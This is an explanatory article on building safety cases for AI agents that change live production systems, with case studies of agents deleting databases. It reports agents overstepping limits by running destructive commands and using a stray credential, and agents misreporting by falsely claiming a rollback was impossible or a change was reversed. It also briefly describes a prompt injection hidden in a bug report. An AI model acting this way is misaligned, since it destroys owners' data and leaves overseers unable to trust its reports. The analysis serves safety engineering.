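# Safety cases for AI agents that take actions in production systems

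## What a safety case is and what an agent in production is

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Engineers write safety cases for oil platforms, nuclear plants, railways and military equipment, usually before an authority decides whether the system may operate. An AI agent is a language model that software connects to tools so that it can carry out a task in many steps, making its own decisions between them. Companies now let such agents change production systems, which are the live databases, cloud infrastructure and deployed software on which real users and records depend. Anyone who gives an agent that power should explain why the arrangement is safe enough, and a safety case could be one way to do so.

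The usual definition of a safety case comes from the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2007), known as Standard 00-56. It requires a contractor to produce "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that makes "a compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that the system is "safe for a given application in a given environment". "Safe" means, roughly, that the contractor has cut the risk as far as is reasonably practicable and that the remaining risk is tolerable. Harm includes damage to property as well as injury, so the definition extends easily to an agent that destroys a company's records without hurting anyone.

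The ministry also counts people, procedures and tools as parts of a "system", along with the software. For an agent, the equivalent system is the deployment, which consists of the model, its prompt, its tools and permissions, the environment and the range of tasks. The safety case should cover all of this, not only the model, because the same model is fairly harmless with a read-only account and dangerous with an administrator's. Under the standard, how much argument a system needs depends on its potential risk, its complexity and how unfamiliar the circumstances are. Guidance to the standard, as reproduced by GlobalSpec, classes automating formerly manual tasks as an unfamiliar solution to a familiar problem and calls for a justification of the new solution. An agent that takes over a database administrator's routine tasks fits that description well.

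### Where the practice came from

On 6 July 1988 an explosion and a series of fires destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 men. Lord Cullen led the public inquiry. According to the energy secretary's summary to the British Parliament (Hansard, 1990), Cullen found that senior managers at the operator, Occidental, "were too easily satisfied that safety was being maintained", and that government inspectors, who had visited regularly and found faults, had paid too little attention to how the company managed safety. Cullen made 106 recommendations. The first, quoted in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018), was that the law should require operators to submit a safety case for each installation. A new platform could not start work until the regulator had accepted its case. The regulator, the HSE, dates the resulting regulations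 to November 1992, with effect from May 1993.

British nuclear engineers had been writing safety cases for reactor designs since the late 1950s, long before Piper Alpha made the practice famous. Railways came under a safety case rule in 1994, and defence followed in 1996, when the second issue of Standard 00-56 made safety cases an essential part of procurement, according to *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016). The paper reviews six British industries and describes a common shift in regulation. Regulators used to prescribe technical requirements, and companies showed that they complied. Now the regulator sets a goal, and the operator has to demonstrate, by whatever means suit its system, that it has met the goal.

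Critics answer that safety cases can also become box-ticking exercises, and Sujan and colleagues found little evidence on how well safety cases work. So the argument for using them with AI agents rests more on the discipline they impose than on measured reductions in accidents.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

Early safety cases were long prose documents, and reviewers had trouble finding the argument in them. In the early 1990s, researchers at the University of York devised Goal Structuring Notation, a way of drawing the argument as a diagram. The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British engineering association, publishes the current rules in its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). A claim appears as a goal, a single sentence that is either true or false. A strategy describes the reasoning that links a goal to the smaller goals beneath it. A solution refers to an item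 of evidence. Context specifies the setting in which the claim is made, and an assumption is a statement deliberately left unsupported.

Imagine an online shop that gives an agent the upkeep of its order database. The agent deletes old rows, rebuilds indexes (the lookup structures that keep searches fast) and alters the layout of tables when developers ask. One small piece of its safety case might read:

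- Goal: The maintenance agent deletes only abandoned shopping carts from the live database.
- Context: "Abandoned" means that no customer has touched the cart for ninety days (illustrative).
- Strategy: Argue from permissions, because the agent's account can delete rows only through one stored procedure, a small program inside the database that rejects more recent carts.
- Assumption: The time of last activity in each row is correct.
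- Solution: Log of a test on a copy of the database, in which engineers attempted 400 forbidden deletions and the database rejected them all (illustrative).

A drawn version would need more boxes, because under the SCSC's rules a solution can support only a goal. It would have to include one sub-claim that the procedure rejects every recent cart and another that the account has no other way to delete rows. The test log supports the first sub-claim quite well but the second much less, since its 400 attempts covered only the routes the engineers thought of. The assumption can also be challenged, because an import from an older system might stamp thousands of active carts with the wrong date. Engineers call such a specific reason for doubt a defeater.

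The notation is useful mainly because it makes gaps easier to find. SCSC states that drawing an argument does not make it true. The defence ministry's guidance, ASEMS's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees*, warns that a poorly made diagram can give a false impression of rigour, because readers can check what is on the page far more easily than they can notice what is missing. The same guidance ranks formal proof and repeatable measurement as the strongest arguments, followed by statistics, then independent review, and finally indirect grounds such as the competence of the staff. An argument based on the shop's database permissions could rank near the top, but one based on the model obeying its instructions in every test would be statistical at best.

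### Why a checklist or a test score is not enough

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) insists that a safety case is an argument about outcomes, and that a list of good practices the developer followed is not one. Suppose the shop's engineers tick off nightly backups, a separate database account for the agent and a trained operator on call. Every item may be true while the agent's account also has permission to delete the backups, and nothing in the list would prompt anyone to notice. An engineer who had to defend the claim "the shop can restore any row the agent deletes" would have to ask what could destroy the backups, and would find the problem fairly soon.

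Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four components: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. Readers presume the system is unsafe until the developer persuades them otherwise. The developer writes the case, somebody else reviews it, and a decision-maker such as a board or a regulator acts on it. A regulator may both review the case and act on it. Their worked sketch covers a general-purpose model open to anyone with an account. It treats the risk as unacceptable if the yearly chance of an event that kills at least a thousand people is one in ten million or more. The shop's problem is much smaller. It has one agent, one database and a known list of tasks, so the developer can write the scope down.

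A benchmark score, the share of a fixed set of test tasks that a model completes correctly, can serve as evidence in a safety case but cannot replace the argument. Suppose a model gets 99% of deletion tasks right and the shop runs 300 jobs a day (both figures are illustrative). If the shop's jobs resemble the test, about three a day will go wrong. Whether the shop can tolerate that depends on what the failures do. Three jobs that leave some stale carts in place do almost no harm, while one that empties the orders table might close the business, yet each failed job lowers the score by the same amount.

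*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) goes further and argues that nobody can list an agent's possible failures at design time, so testing alone can never give the assurance that safety-critical use demands. That seems right about the agent's mistakes, which are open-ended, but less obviously right about their effects, because the shop can list every tool and permission its agent holds. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) compares agentic AI, which is just beginning to mature, with aviation and car-making, which matured only once they had graded levels of assurance. These levels were tied to the consequences of failure and let evidence carry over from one product to another.

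### From a model's output to a change in a live system

An agent consists of more than a language model. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from Australia's cyber security agency and its partners, also lists external tools, data sources, memory and planning workflows. *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework*, Mondaq's summary of the regulator IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), adds the agent's instructions and gives examples of tools, including some that write to files and databases.

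The model receives a prompt, which is text containing the shop's standing instructions, the day's task ("clear out abandoned carts"), descriptions of the available tools and the results of any earlier steps. The model responds with more text. If that text names a tool and its inputs in an agreed format, it is a tool call. Suppose the shop has not yet built its stored procedure, and the tool accepts any database command. The model writes a command to delete all carts older than ninety days, but at this point the command is only text and no carts have been deleted.

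An ordinary program around the model now reads the call and sends the command to the database with a credential, a password or token that proves which account is asking. The database checks whether that account has the right to delete rows from that table. If it does, the database runs the command, whether the deletion is sensible or disastrous. Once the database commits the change, every customer and every other program sees the new state. The program then adds the result to the prompt, perhaps "48,112 rows deleted" (illustrative), and the model chooses its next step. Such commands are usually written in SQL, where the clause that limits a deletion to old rows is optional. If the model leaves it out, the command is still valid and empties the table.

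Unlike a chatbot that gives bad advice, an agent can act on a bad decision itself. *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that patches software, runs tests, obtains a human approval and deploys the release. An attacker hides an instruction in a bug report that tells the agent to deploy immediately, and the agent reads the report as part of its work. In this kind of attack, called prompt injection, the agent follows instructions hidden in data as if its user had given them. Without an outside check, the decision to deploy depends only on the model, which is the component the attacker is trying to manipulate.

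It is also not enough for each action to be allowed, because a sequence of allowed actions can still break a rule of the system as a whole (Lotfi and Karim, 2026, *Securing Agentic AI*). The shop's agent might move last year's orders into an archive table on Monday, as instructed, and then lose them on Friday by deleting that table during a permitted clean-up of tables that no program uses.

Careful teams first try changes in staging, a test copy of the production system with its own data. The two often run identical software, and a single address or credential may determine which one a command reaches. Agents have deleted live data. Much of the evidence in a safety case also comes from staging. The shop's log of 400 rejected deletions supports a claim about the live database only if the agent's account has the same permissions there as in staging.

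### Safety cases enter AI policy

Safety cases entered AI policy in 2024. Britain's AI Safety Institute (AISI), renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, adopted the definition in Standard 00-56 and began to commission sketches of cases for models more advanced than those that existed then. It noted that two developers had already included the idea in their plans. Anthropic planned "affirmative cases" for highly capable models, and Google DeepMind planned a safety case that a red team, testers who play the attacker, would validate. The institute did not think anyone could yet write a full case for much more advanced models, because every method of measuring or reducing their risks depended on unanswered research questions. Models have become far more capable since. Research on safety cases has also grown, and *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026)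 cites work on cases that change over time and on cases about manipulation by misaligned models.

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, supplied the vocabulary that much of this work uses. They sorted the arguments a developer could make into four categories:

- Inability: the AI system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without restrictions.
- Control: the system might be able to cause one if left free, but the measures around it prevent this.
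- Trustworthiness: the system could cause serious harm but reliably behaves as its developers intend.
- Deference: AI advisers at least as credible as human decision-makers judge the system to be safe.

Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move down this list as AI grew more powerful. They had in mind catastrophes on the scale of thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, which may well be beyond a given model. The order works differently for an agent in production. Any model good enough to maintain a database can write the one line of text that empties a table, so the shop cannot argue from inability at all. It has to start with control, which in this scheme covers both the limits on the agent's permissions and any checks on its actions, and then ask how much of the case still depends on trustworthiness.

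### Software without a specification

Conventional assurance compares software with a specification. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), the ministry's guidance on what a case should contain, calls for evidence that the safety requirements are valid, that engineers can trace derived requirements back to their source, and that the requirements match the system as designed and implemented. This is routine for the shop's stored procedure, which must reject carts with activity in the last ninety days. One line of code implements that requirement, and a test exercises the line.

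The model's behaviour comes instead from training, which adjusted an enormous set of numbers until the outputs scored well on examples and feedback. The result contains no line of code that states a rule about shopping carts. The rule is a sentence in the model's prompt. The model may follow it nearly always, but an engineer cannot find a part of the model that guarantees it will.

One possible solution is to state the rules formally and check the agent's plans against them automatically. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of such methods, finds the approach fragile at every stage. A formal rule may misstate what people meant, a checker may use an inaccurate model of the system, and enforcement may block a single bad action while the task as a whole remains unsafe. The shop would soon run into the first problem. If its rule defined an abandoned cart as one with no activity for ninety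 days, it would include older carts that a fraud investigator might still need.

However, much of the deployment is not learned. The permissions, the stored procedure and the backup system all have specifications, so engineers can check them by the old methods. The safety case is easier to make when more of its claim rests on these parts. They can support almost all of the claim that the agent deletes only abandoned carts. They can support less of the claim that it alters table layouts only in ways that keep the shop running, because that job requires broad permissions and the model must still judge which alteration is right.

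## How agents have damaged live systems

Between July 2025 and April 2026, agents deleted the live databases of three small organisations. In each case, someone involved published enough detail for outsiders to follow what happened, including which safeguards failed and which held. The accounts come from the people who lost the data or from the company that hosted it, so each source has some interest in who is blamed.

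### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, spent nine days building an app with Replit, a service whose agent writes and hosts software from plain-language requests. SaaStr said the app's database held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change anything. During the freeze, the agent queried the database, got empty results and ran the command `npm run db:push`, according to heise's *Artificial intelligence*, a German news report that relied on Lemkin's screenshots of the agent's messages.

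Commands of this kind change a database to match the layout defined in the program's code. Prisma, which makes one such tool, intends them for development, but Lemkin's app used a single database for previews, testing and production, which SaaStr had not realised. The agent could therefore destroy the live records through its ordinary working connection, without having to find another credential.

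The agent had a file of standing instructions to change nothing without permission and to show every proposed change first. SaaStr also counted eleven warnings in capital letters. It later concluded that Replit's design had no way to enforce a freeze, so the freeze existed only as text for the model to read.

The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. But Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, described a rollback that covered database changes, and Lemkin got the data back. He told Fortune (2025) that he should have challenged the agent's statement. The damage was modest. According to heise, the app was a demo, though it held real data, and Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work. Replit now keeps development and production databases separate.

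### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers online courses. On the evening of 26 February 2026 he was moving a different website to AWS, Amazon's cloud service, with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. He used Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud infrastructure according to written descriptions and keeps a "state file", a record of everything it manages. To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month he put the new site into the Terraform setup that already ran the course platform. The agent advised him to keep the two apart. The rest went as follows, as Grigorev recounts in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*:

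1. The state file was still on his old computer. Without it, Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as missing and began to build everything again. Grigorev saw the long list of new resources and stopped the run, but some duplicates already existed.
2. He asked the agent to work out which resources were new, meaning to delete only the duplicates.
3. Meanwhile he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer and pointed the agent to it. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the entire course platform.
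4. The agent announced that it would run `terraform destroy`, because removing the resources through Terraform would be cleaner. Grigorev found this logical and let it go ahead.

The command deleted the platform's database, network and load balancers, along with two and a half years of homework and projects. One database table held 1,943,200 rows. The automatic database snapshots disappeared too. To get a quick answer from AWS, Grigorev had to buy a support plan that added about 10% to his cloud bill. Support staff found one snapshot that he could not see in his console and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

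The agent used the AWS access that Grigorev had set up on his own computer. Unlike Lemkin, he had a chance to stop the destructive command, but he let it run because the agent's explanation made sense. The explanation would have been correct a little earlier, when the newer state file was in place and `terraform destroy` would have removed the duplicates. By the time the command ran, the older state file was in place, so it removed the platform instead. A person who approves a command by reading it cannot see which of these it will do. Grigorev blames himself for relying too much on the agent, and he now runs every Terraform command by hand.

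### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, an agent (the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6) was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment. It encountered a credential mismatch and decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage, at the hosting provider Railway.

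In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, says the agent found a token in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token for adding and removing web domains, but it also allowed its holder to delete storage. The agent sent Railway a single `volumeDelete` request, which deleted the production database and the backups that Railway kept on the same volume. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

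Cursor's built-in rules and PocketOS's own project rules failed to prevent the deletion. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent quoted a ban on destructive commands in git, a tool that tracks versions of code, and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The ban did not clearly cover a request to a hosting provider, and written rules often have such gaps. Crane calls the explanation a confession, but it is rather weak evidence about the cause, because the model wrote it afterwards and could have produced a plausible one whatever had led to the deletion. The record of the agent's calls is more reliable.

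Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token has full power over an account. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway answered in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that narrower tokens existed, but that the steps for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious. By both accounts, this token could do far more than its job required. According to Crane, Railway's chief executive replied that such a deletion should be impossible and added, "We have evals for this." Railway's dashboard delayed deletions by 48 hours, but the agent had called an older API that deleted immediately.

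When Crane published his article, about 30 hours after the deletion, PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup and its customers were rebuilding their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Techzine therefore reported that PocketOS could not fully recover the data from recent months. On 27 April, however, Crane posted that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces his message. Abdelwahab wrote that PocketOS was back "with all their data" and that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site.

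The later account of the recovery is more credible. Crane had publicly attacked Railway and contacted lawyers, so he had good reason to contradict the company if the recovery had failed. However, the evidence that the recovery was complete comes mainly from Railway. The rental firms still spent a weekend serving customers whose bookings they could not look up.

### Amazon's disputed outage

In December 2025, AWS had an interruption to Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending. It lasted 13 hours, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. The newspaper's four sources said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes, and that Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment. The agent had the same permissions as the engineer, and nobody else had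 to approve the change.

Amazon rejects the newspaper's explanation. It attributes the interruption to a user's error, a misconfigured role (a set of permissions), and argues that any developer tool or manual action could have had the same result. It also says that the interruption affected only one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer asked about it. Amazon calls the Financial Times' claim of a second AWS outage entirely false. After a dispute in March 2026 over outages of its shopping site, Amazon said that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools and that its cause was unrelated to AI.

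A safety case covers the whole deployment, including its permissions, so it matters little whether the December outage is classed as an "AI error" or an "access error". Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", and it called the involvement of an AI tool a coincidence. Its remedy, a mandatory review by a colleague before anyone accesses production, would have been just as relevant if Kiro's judgement had been the main cause. The public evidence consists of accounts from anonymous sources and a conflicting company statement, so the outage supports fewer conclusions than the three database deletions do.

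### What two collections of incidents contain

To find which kinds of damage are common among reported cases, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files for *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults, and the rest from social media, forums, blogs and a database of security flaws. The researchers developed their categories by hand from 100 reports, had an agent label all 290, and then reviewed its labels.

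Of the 207 reports in which damage was measured, 158 described confirmed harm and 49 described a demonstrated attack. Overwriting or corrupting files accounted for 44% of these cases, deletion for 39% and leaks of secrets for 17%. In 42%, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on, to system files, personal files or secrets. Among cases where the report made clear whether recovery was possible, 40% involved total or partial permanent loss, and another 29% took the user substantial effort to repair.

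These figures mostly concern programmers' own computers, which often have no backup, so they may overstate the share of permanent loss in a well-run production system. The demonstrated attacks probably also raise the share of leaks, since password theft is a natural choice for a security researcher's demonstration. The 42% is more troubling for production, because users tend to think of the project folder as the boundary when they give an agent a task.

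Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, studied operational failures, meaning unintended harm during ordinary use with no attacker involved. They collected 16,586 fault reports (GitHub issues) for 13 coding models and tools. Three language models narrowed these to 789 candidates by majority vote, and three human reviewers confirmed 547 as failures. The reviewers rated 326 of them, nearly 60%, as high or critical in severity. Of the 547 failures, 170 involved data loss, 101 involved security breaches and 411 involved system degradation, with many counted in more than one category. Over 65% of the failures arose while the agent was fixing bugs or setting up and configuring systems, tasks similar to a maintenance agent's routine work.

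The incidents that this study classes as "critical" vary widely. In one, an agent deleted 3,000 lines of working code. In another, a developer asked an agent to set up cloud infrastructure for a small test dataset, and the agent chose a database that cost $375 a month and needlessly duplicated other services. The developer noticed six months later, when a $2,400 bill arrived for something that should have cost about $30. Nothing had crashed or disappeared, so a safety case that considered only deleted data would miss this kind of harm.

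### Why the reports give no failure rate

A failure rate is the number of harmful runs divided by the total number of runs. Public reports include only some of the harmful runs and don't give the total. Dividing Al Hasan and Biswas's 547 failures by their 16,586 issues gives about 3.3%, but that is a share of complaints and excludes the millions of tasks that nobody complained about.

Comparisons between products fail for the same reason. Zhong and colleagues' collection contains 97 reports about Claude Code and 37 about Cursor, but nobody can tell which product is more dangerous without knowing how many sessions each has run. If Claude Code had run ten million sessions and Cursor two million (both figures are illustrative), the rates would be 9.7 and 18.5 reports per million sessions, and Cursor would look almost twice as dangerous despite having fewer reports.

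The count of incidents is unreliable too. People are much more likely to report a deleted database than a slightly wrong index, so severe cases are probably over-represented, and the 60% rated high or critical is weak evidence about agents' mistakes in general. But some serious cases stay hidden because companies review their outages internally. The December outage at Amazon became widely known only because employees talked to a newspaper. In 8% of Zhong and colleagues' reports that recorded whether the user noticed the harm, the user never did, typically because the agent had silently leaked a credential.

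The attention an incident gets also depends on who reports it. Lemkin and Crane reached a large audience within days, but *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a thread on Railway's support forum, shows no replies. In it, a customer, johanstivenrengifo, wrote that he had asked Railway's built-in agent to analyse a connection error, and that the agent deleted his database and the disk with its data, leaving an empty disk behind. The deleted disk had held about 400 megabytes of backups of a production database.

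Even incident databases meant to correct for this can preserve early mistakes. The OECD runs a public incident monitor with AI-generated summaries. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) lists Grigorev's data as lost, and OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) includes "significant data loss" among the consequences. Both owners got their data back, so counting these entries as permanent losses would overstate the total by two.

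Estimating how often agents cause damage requires counted runs, either from an operator's own logs or from a controlled trial such as the database experiment in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026). Public reports can still show that a kind of failure is possible. After the PocketOS incident, nobody can assume without further argument that an agent working on a staging task will leave production alone.

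### Recurring patterns

Confusion between environments played a part in all three deletions. Lemkin's app had one database where he expected several, Grigorev's agent worked from a record of the wrong infrastructure, and Crane's agent wrote that it had mistaken a production volume for a staging one. A more careful model would help, but it would still rely on its tools to tell which environment it was in. The online shop from the earlier example would do better to keep any address or credential that leads to the live database out of staging sessions.

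The credentials were also broader than the work required. The PocketOS incident shows that a safety case has to cover every credential the agent can reach, including forgotten ones, and not just the account the company assigned to it. The shop could restrict its agent to one stored procedure and still lose the orders table if the agent could read a configuration file containing an administrator's password.

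At DataTalks.Club and PocketOS, the call that destroyed the data also removed the backups the owner was counting on. Kaya and colleagues observe that in all three cases a layer beyond the agent's reach saved the data, but this offers little reassurance because the owners had not planned on those layers. Grigorev did not know that AWS held another snapshot, Crane did not know whether Railway could recover anything, and Lemkin believed for a while that no rollback existed. A safety case written the day before any of these incidents could not have cited the layer that saved the data. Grigorev has since set up a nightly job that restores a backup and runs a query on it, and a safety case could cite a log of such restores as evidence.

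Operators also relied on instructions as if they were enforced. In 56 of their 290 reports, Zhong and colleagues found that the model had not followed an explicit instruction. The model ignored the instruction in 38 reports, and in 28 the software around the model had dropped it from the prompt while shortening a long session (some reports involve both). Better training might reduce the first problem but not the second, because the model no longer receives the instruction. The shop can write "never delete orders" in the prompt, but it needs other support for the claim that the agent cannot delete orders.

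Finally, agents gave false accounts of what they had done. Al Hasan and Biswas describe a developer who told an agent to add new code to a production system without modifying anything that already existed. The agent changed a configuration file, and the system failed to start. The agent then falsely claimed to have reversed the change. Where Zhong and colleagues could tell from a report how the agent reacted, it had carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases and made false statements about the events in 11%. False statements do further damage when they delay a recovery, as the one about the rollback nearly did for Lemkin. So if the shop's agent reports that it deleted 48,112 abandoned carts, the shop should take the number from the database's own log and keep that log where the agent cannot write to it.

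## From hazards to a claim about acceptable risk

"The model is safe" would be a poor top-level claim for the shop's safety case because it leaves out the rest of the deployment and does not specify what counts as harm.

A system can also cause harm while every part of it works as intended. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, give the example of the Mars Polar Lander. When the spacecraft unfolded its legs, the leg sensors produced false signals. The landing software interpreted these as touchdown and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. Engineers knew the sensors behaved like this, but nobody had put it in the software's requirements. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems* (2025) makes the same point about AI, which can operate exactly as it was trained and still lead to a hazard. The shop's agent might correctly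 delete a table that no program mentions, even though the accountants open it by hand once a year.

The shop has to describe its deployment precisely enough for a reviewer to notice when the deployment changes. From here on, suppose the agent cleans up and migrates the orders database. A migration changes the layout of the tables and may move their rows. All the shop's figures are illustrative.

- Model: one named version of a language model from an outside supplier.
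- Prompt: the standing instructions, stored under a version number.
- Tools: a query tool that only reads, the stored procedure that deletes abandoned carts, and a migration tool.
- Permissions: one database account, which can run the procedure and can alter or remove tables.
- Environment: the live orders database, which customers use day and night, and a staging copy.
- Tasks: cart clean-up, archiving, index rebuilds and the migrations that developers request, at 200 tasks a day or 73,000 a year.

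The shop doesn't fully control the first item, since a supplier may update a model without notice, as *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* points out. The last item is easy to write too loosely. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) limit their method to agents with a specific task, because nobody can state precise safety requirements for an agent that might do anything. Even their small example, a calendar agent with three tools, can go wrong in a way that is hard to foresee. The agent moves a meeting that clashes with a medical appointment and reveals the appointment to colleagues in the email about the change. If the shop's list of tasks ended with "and other database work as needed", its engineers could not work out what to protect against.

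### From losses to constraints

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method based on the work of Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT. Analysts use it to identify how the system as a whole could get into a dangerous state, whether or not anything has failed. With older methods, they mostly ask which component might fail.

The analysis begins with losses, meaning harm to anything a stakeholder values and is not prepared to lose. Doshi and colleagues, who adapted STPA to agents, list everyone the agent affects, write down what each person values, and turn each value into a loss. The shop's customers expect it to know what they ordered and paid for, so one loss is the permanent loss of customer records. They also expect privacy, so another is the disclosure of their data. The shop wants to keep selling, so a third is the interruption of sales.

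A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to describe the whole system and leave causes for later. They also advise against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard, because the list of hazards is supposed to define what "unsafe" means. And a hazard must be a state that the system never needs to be in. "The agent can delete rows" fails this test, because the agent needs that power for its job, but "the agent can delete the backups" passes. For lost records and interrupted sales, the shop might list three hazards (disclosure would need its own):

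- Records that the shop still needs are missing from the live database.
- The shop has no up-to-date copy of its records that would survive the destruction of the live database.
- The layout of the tables does not match what the shop's programs expect.

None of these is a loss yet. The shop can restore missing rows from a good copy, and the lack of a copy does no harm until something destroys the original. A system can stay in a hazardous state for weeks, which gives people time to notice. Google's site reliability engineers describe a missed opportunity of this kind in an article for the computing association USENIX. One of Google's programs lowers the computing quota of internal services that consistently use less than their share. In 2021 it received far too low a figure for a critical service and calculated a quota well below what the service was using. The system delayed the cut for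 several weeks so that someone could intervene, but it didn't notify anyone. The cut then took effect and caused a significant outage.

Next, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram with commands running downwards and feedback running upwards. Developers and an on-call administrator give the agent tasks, the agent sends commands to its tools, and the tools change the database. Row counts and error messages return as feedback. Every controller acts on a process model, which is its representation of whatever it controls. The agent's process model depends heavily on what its prompt currently contains, so the agent can be wrong about which database it is working on. Leveson and Thomas stress that an arrow in the diagram shows only that a controller can send a command. The recipient may not obey it, so putting a rule in the agent's prompt does not guarantee that the agent will follow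 it.

Such a diagram also makes missing people easier to spot. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA and two related methods to a coding agent inside a generic AI company, which they reconstructed from public documents. The documents described mechanisms that enforce limits, such as lists of permitted commands, but did not identify who writes those limits. They also identified someone who could expand a deployment but nobody who could reduce it. The researchers acknowledge that real companies may well have such people, but the shop should be able to name its own. Carlucci and colleagues also questioned whether monitoring with a 30-minute delay is fast enough for an agent. At 200 evenly spaced tasks a day, the shop's agent starts one about every seven minutes, so it would begin four more before such a monitor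 raised the alarm about the first.

The analysts then take each command in turn and ask when it would lead to a hazard. Leveson and Thomas list four ways this can happen and call the list provably complete. Each unsafe control action has to include its context, because deleting a table is ordinary work but deleting it before copying its rows is unsafe. The analysts then turn each unsafe control action into a constraint, such as "the agent must not delete a table before copying its rows."

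| Type of unsafe control action | Example in the shop | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| The agent does not give a command that the system needs | A migration stops the checkout from saving orders, and the agent does not restore the old layout | The agent must restore the old layout if the checkout cannot save orders |
| The agent gives a command that causes a hazard | The agent deletes orders that customers can still return | The agent must not delete an order before its retention period ends |
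| The agent gives a command too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent deletes the old orders table before the new one holds all its rows | The agent must not delete a table until another holds every row the shop needs |
| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | The agent locks the orders table for ten minutes while customers are paying | The agent must not lock the orders table for more than five seconds |

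A fifth constraint follows from the hazard of having no surviving copy. The shop must always hold an up-to-date copy of its customer records that the agent cannot change or delete. A daily backup does not meet this constraint, because if the shop makes a backup at 2 a.m. and the agent empties the table at 6 p.m., the shop permanently loses sixteen hours of orders.

The constraints do not specify whether a permission, a gate or the model's own judgement should enforce them. Leveson and Thomas also tell analysts to keep an unsafe action on the list even if a safeguard against it exists, because the safeguard may not work in the worst case.

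Finally, the analysts look for scenarios that would explain each unsafe action. Google's engineers found that they often understood a controller's commands better than the feedback it receives. The shop might have the same problem. Some databases give a quick estimate of the number of rows in a table as well as an exact count. If the agent compares two estimates, it may conclude that a copy is complete and delete the original while the copy is still missing some orders.

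The claim that the shop has found its important hazards needs its own support. Leveson writes that STPA has found everything the older methods found, and more, in every comparison, though she is not a neutral judge. Google's engineers report finding hundreds of scenarios, with each analysis taking some engineer-weeks. Neither result shows that a given list is complete, and Carlucci and colleagues expect different analysts to derive different hazards from the same material. A second team could provide support by repeating the analysis without seeing the first list.

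### Three ways to set the limit

STPA produces constraints but no figure for how often the shop could tolerate a breach. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* sorts AI developers' claims into assertion-based, constraint-based and capability-based types, which can overlap. It does this partly because a "robustness claim" may mean quite different things to different teams. The shop's five constraints translate easily into constraint-based claims. A capability-based claim that the model is unable to destroy data fails for the same reason as an argument from inability. The top claim is probably best written as an assertion about the whole deployment, with a limit on the risk. There are three common ways to choose that limit.

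One way to define acceptable risk is to set a numerical target. Reliability engineers already use a similar target called an error budget, the amount of failure a team allows a service over a given period. Google's engineers write that losses such as privacy breaches and lost data now need a budget of zero. Zero is a sensible design goal, since nobody should plan to lose customers' orders, but a safety case can't claim it because no amount of evidence could show that the rate is exactly zero.

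Leveson and Thomas have a deeper objection to numbers: probabilities of failure assume that failures occur at random, and they argue that neither software nor people fail at random. They mention a manufacturer that expected battery cells on an aircraft to vent once in 10 million flight hours. Two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The objection is a good reason to distrust a figure calculated from the reliability of individual parts, but it has less force against a limit on how often the whole deployment causes a loss. Over thousands of varied tasks, an agent's errors do have a frequency, though it may change whenever the deployment or the mix of tasks changes.

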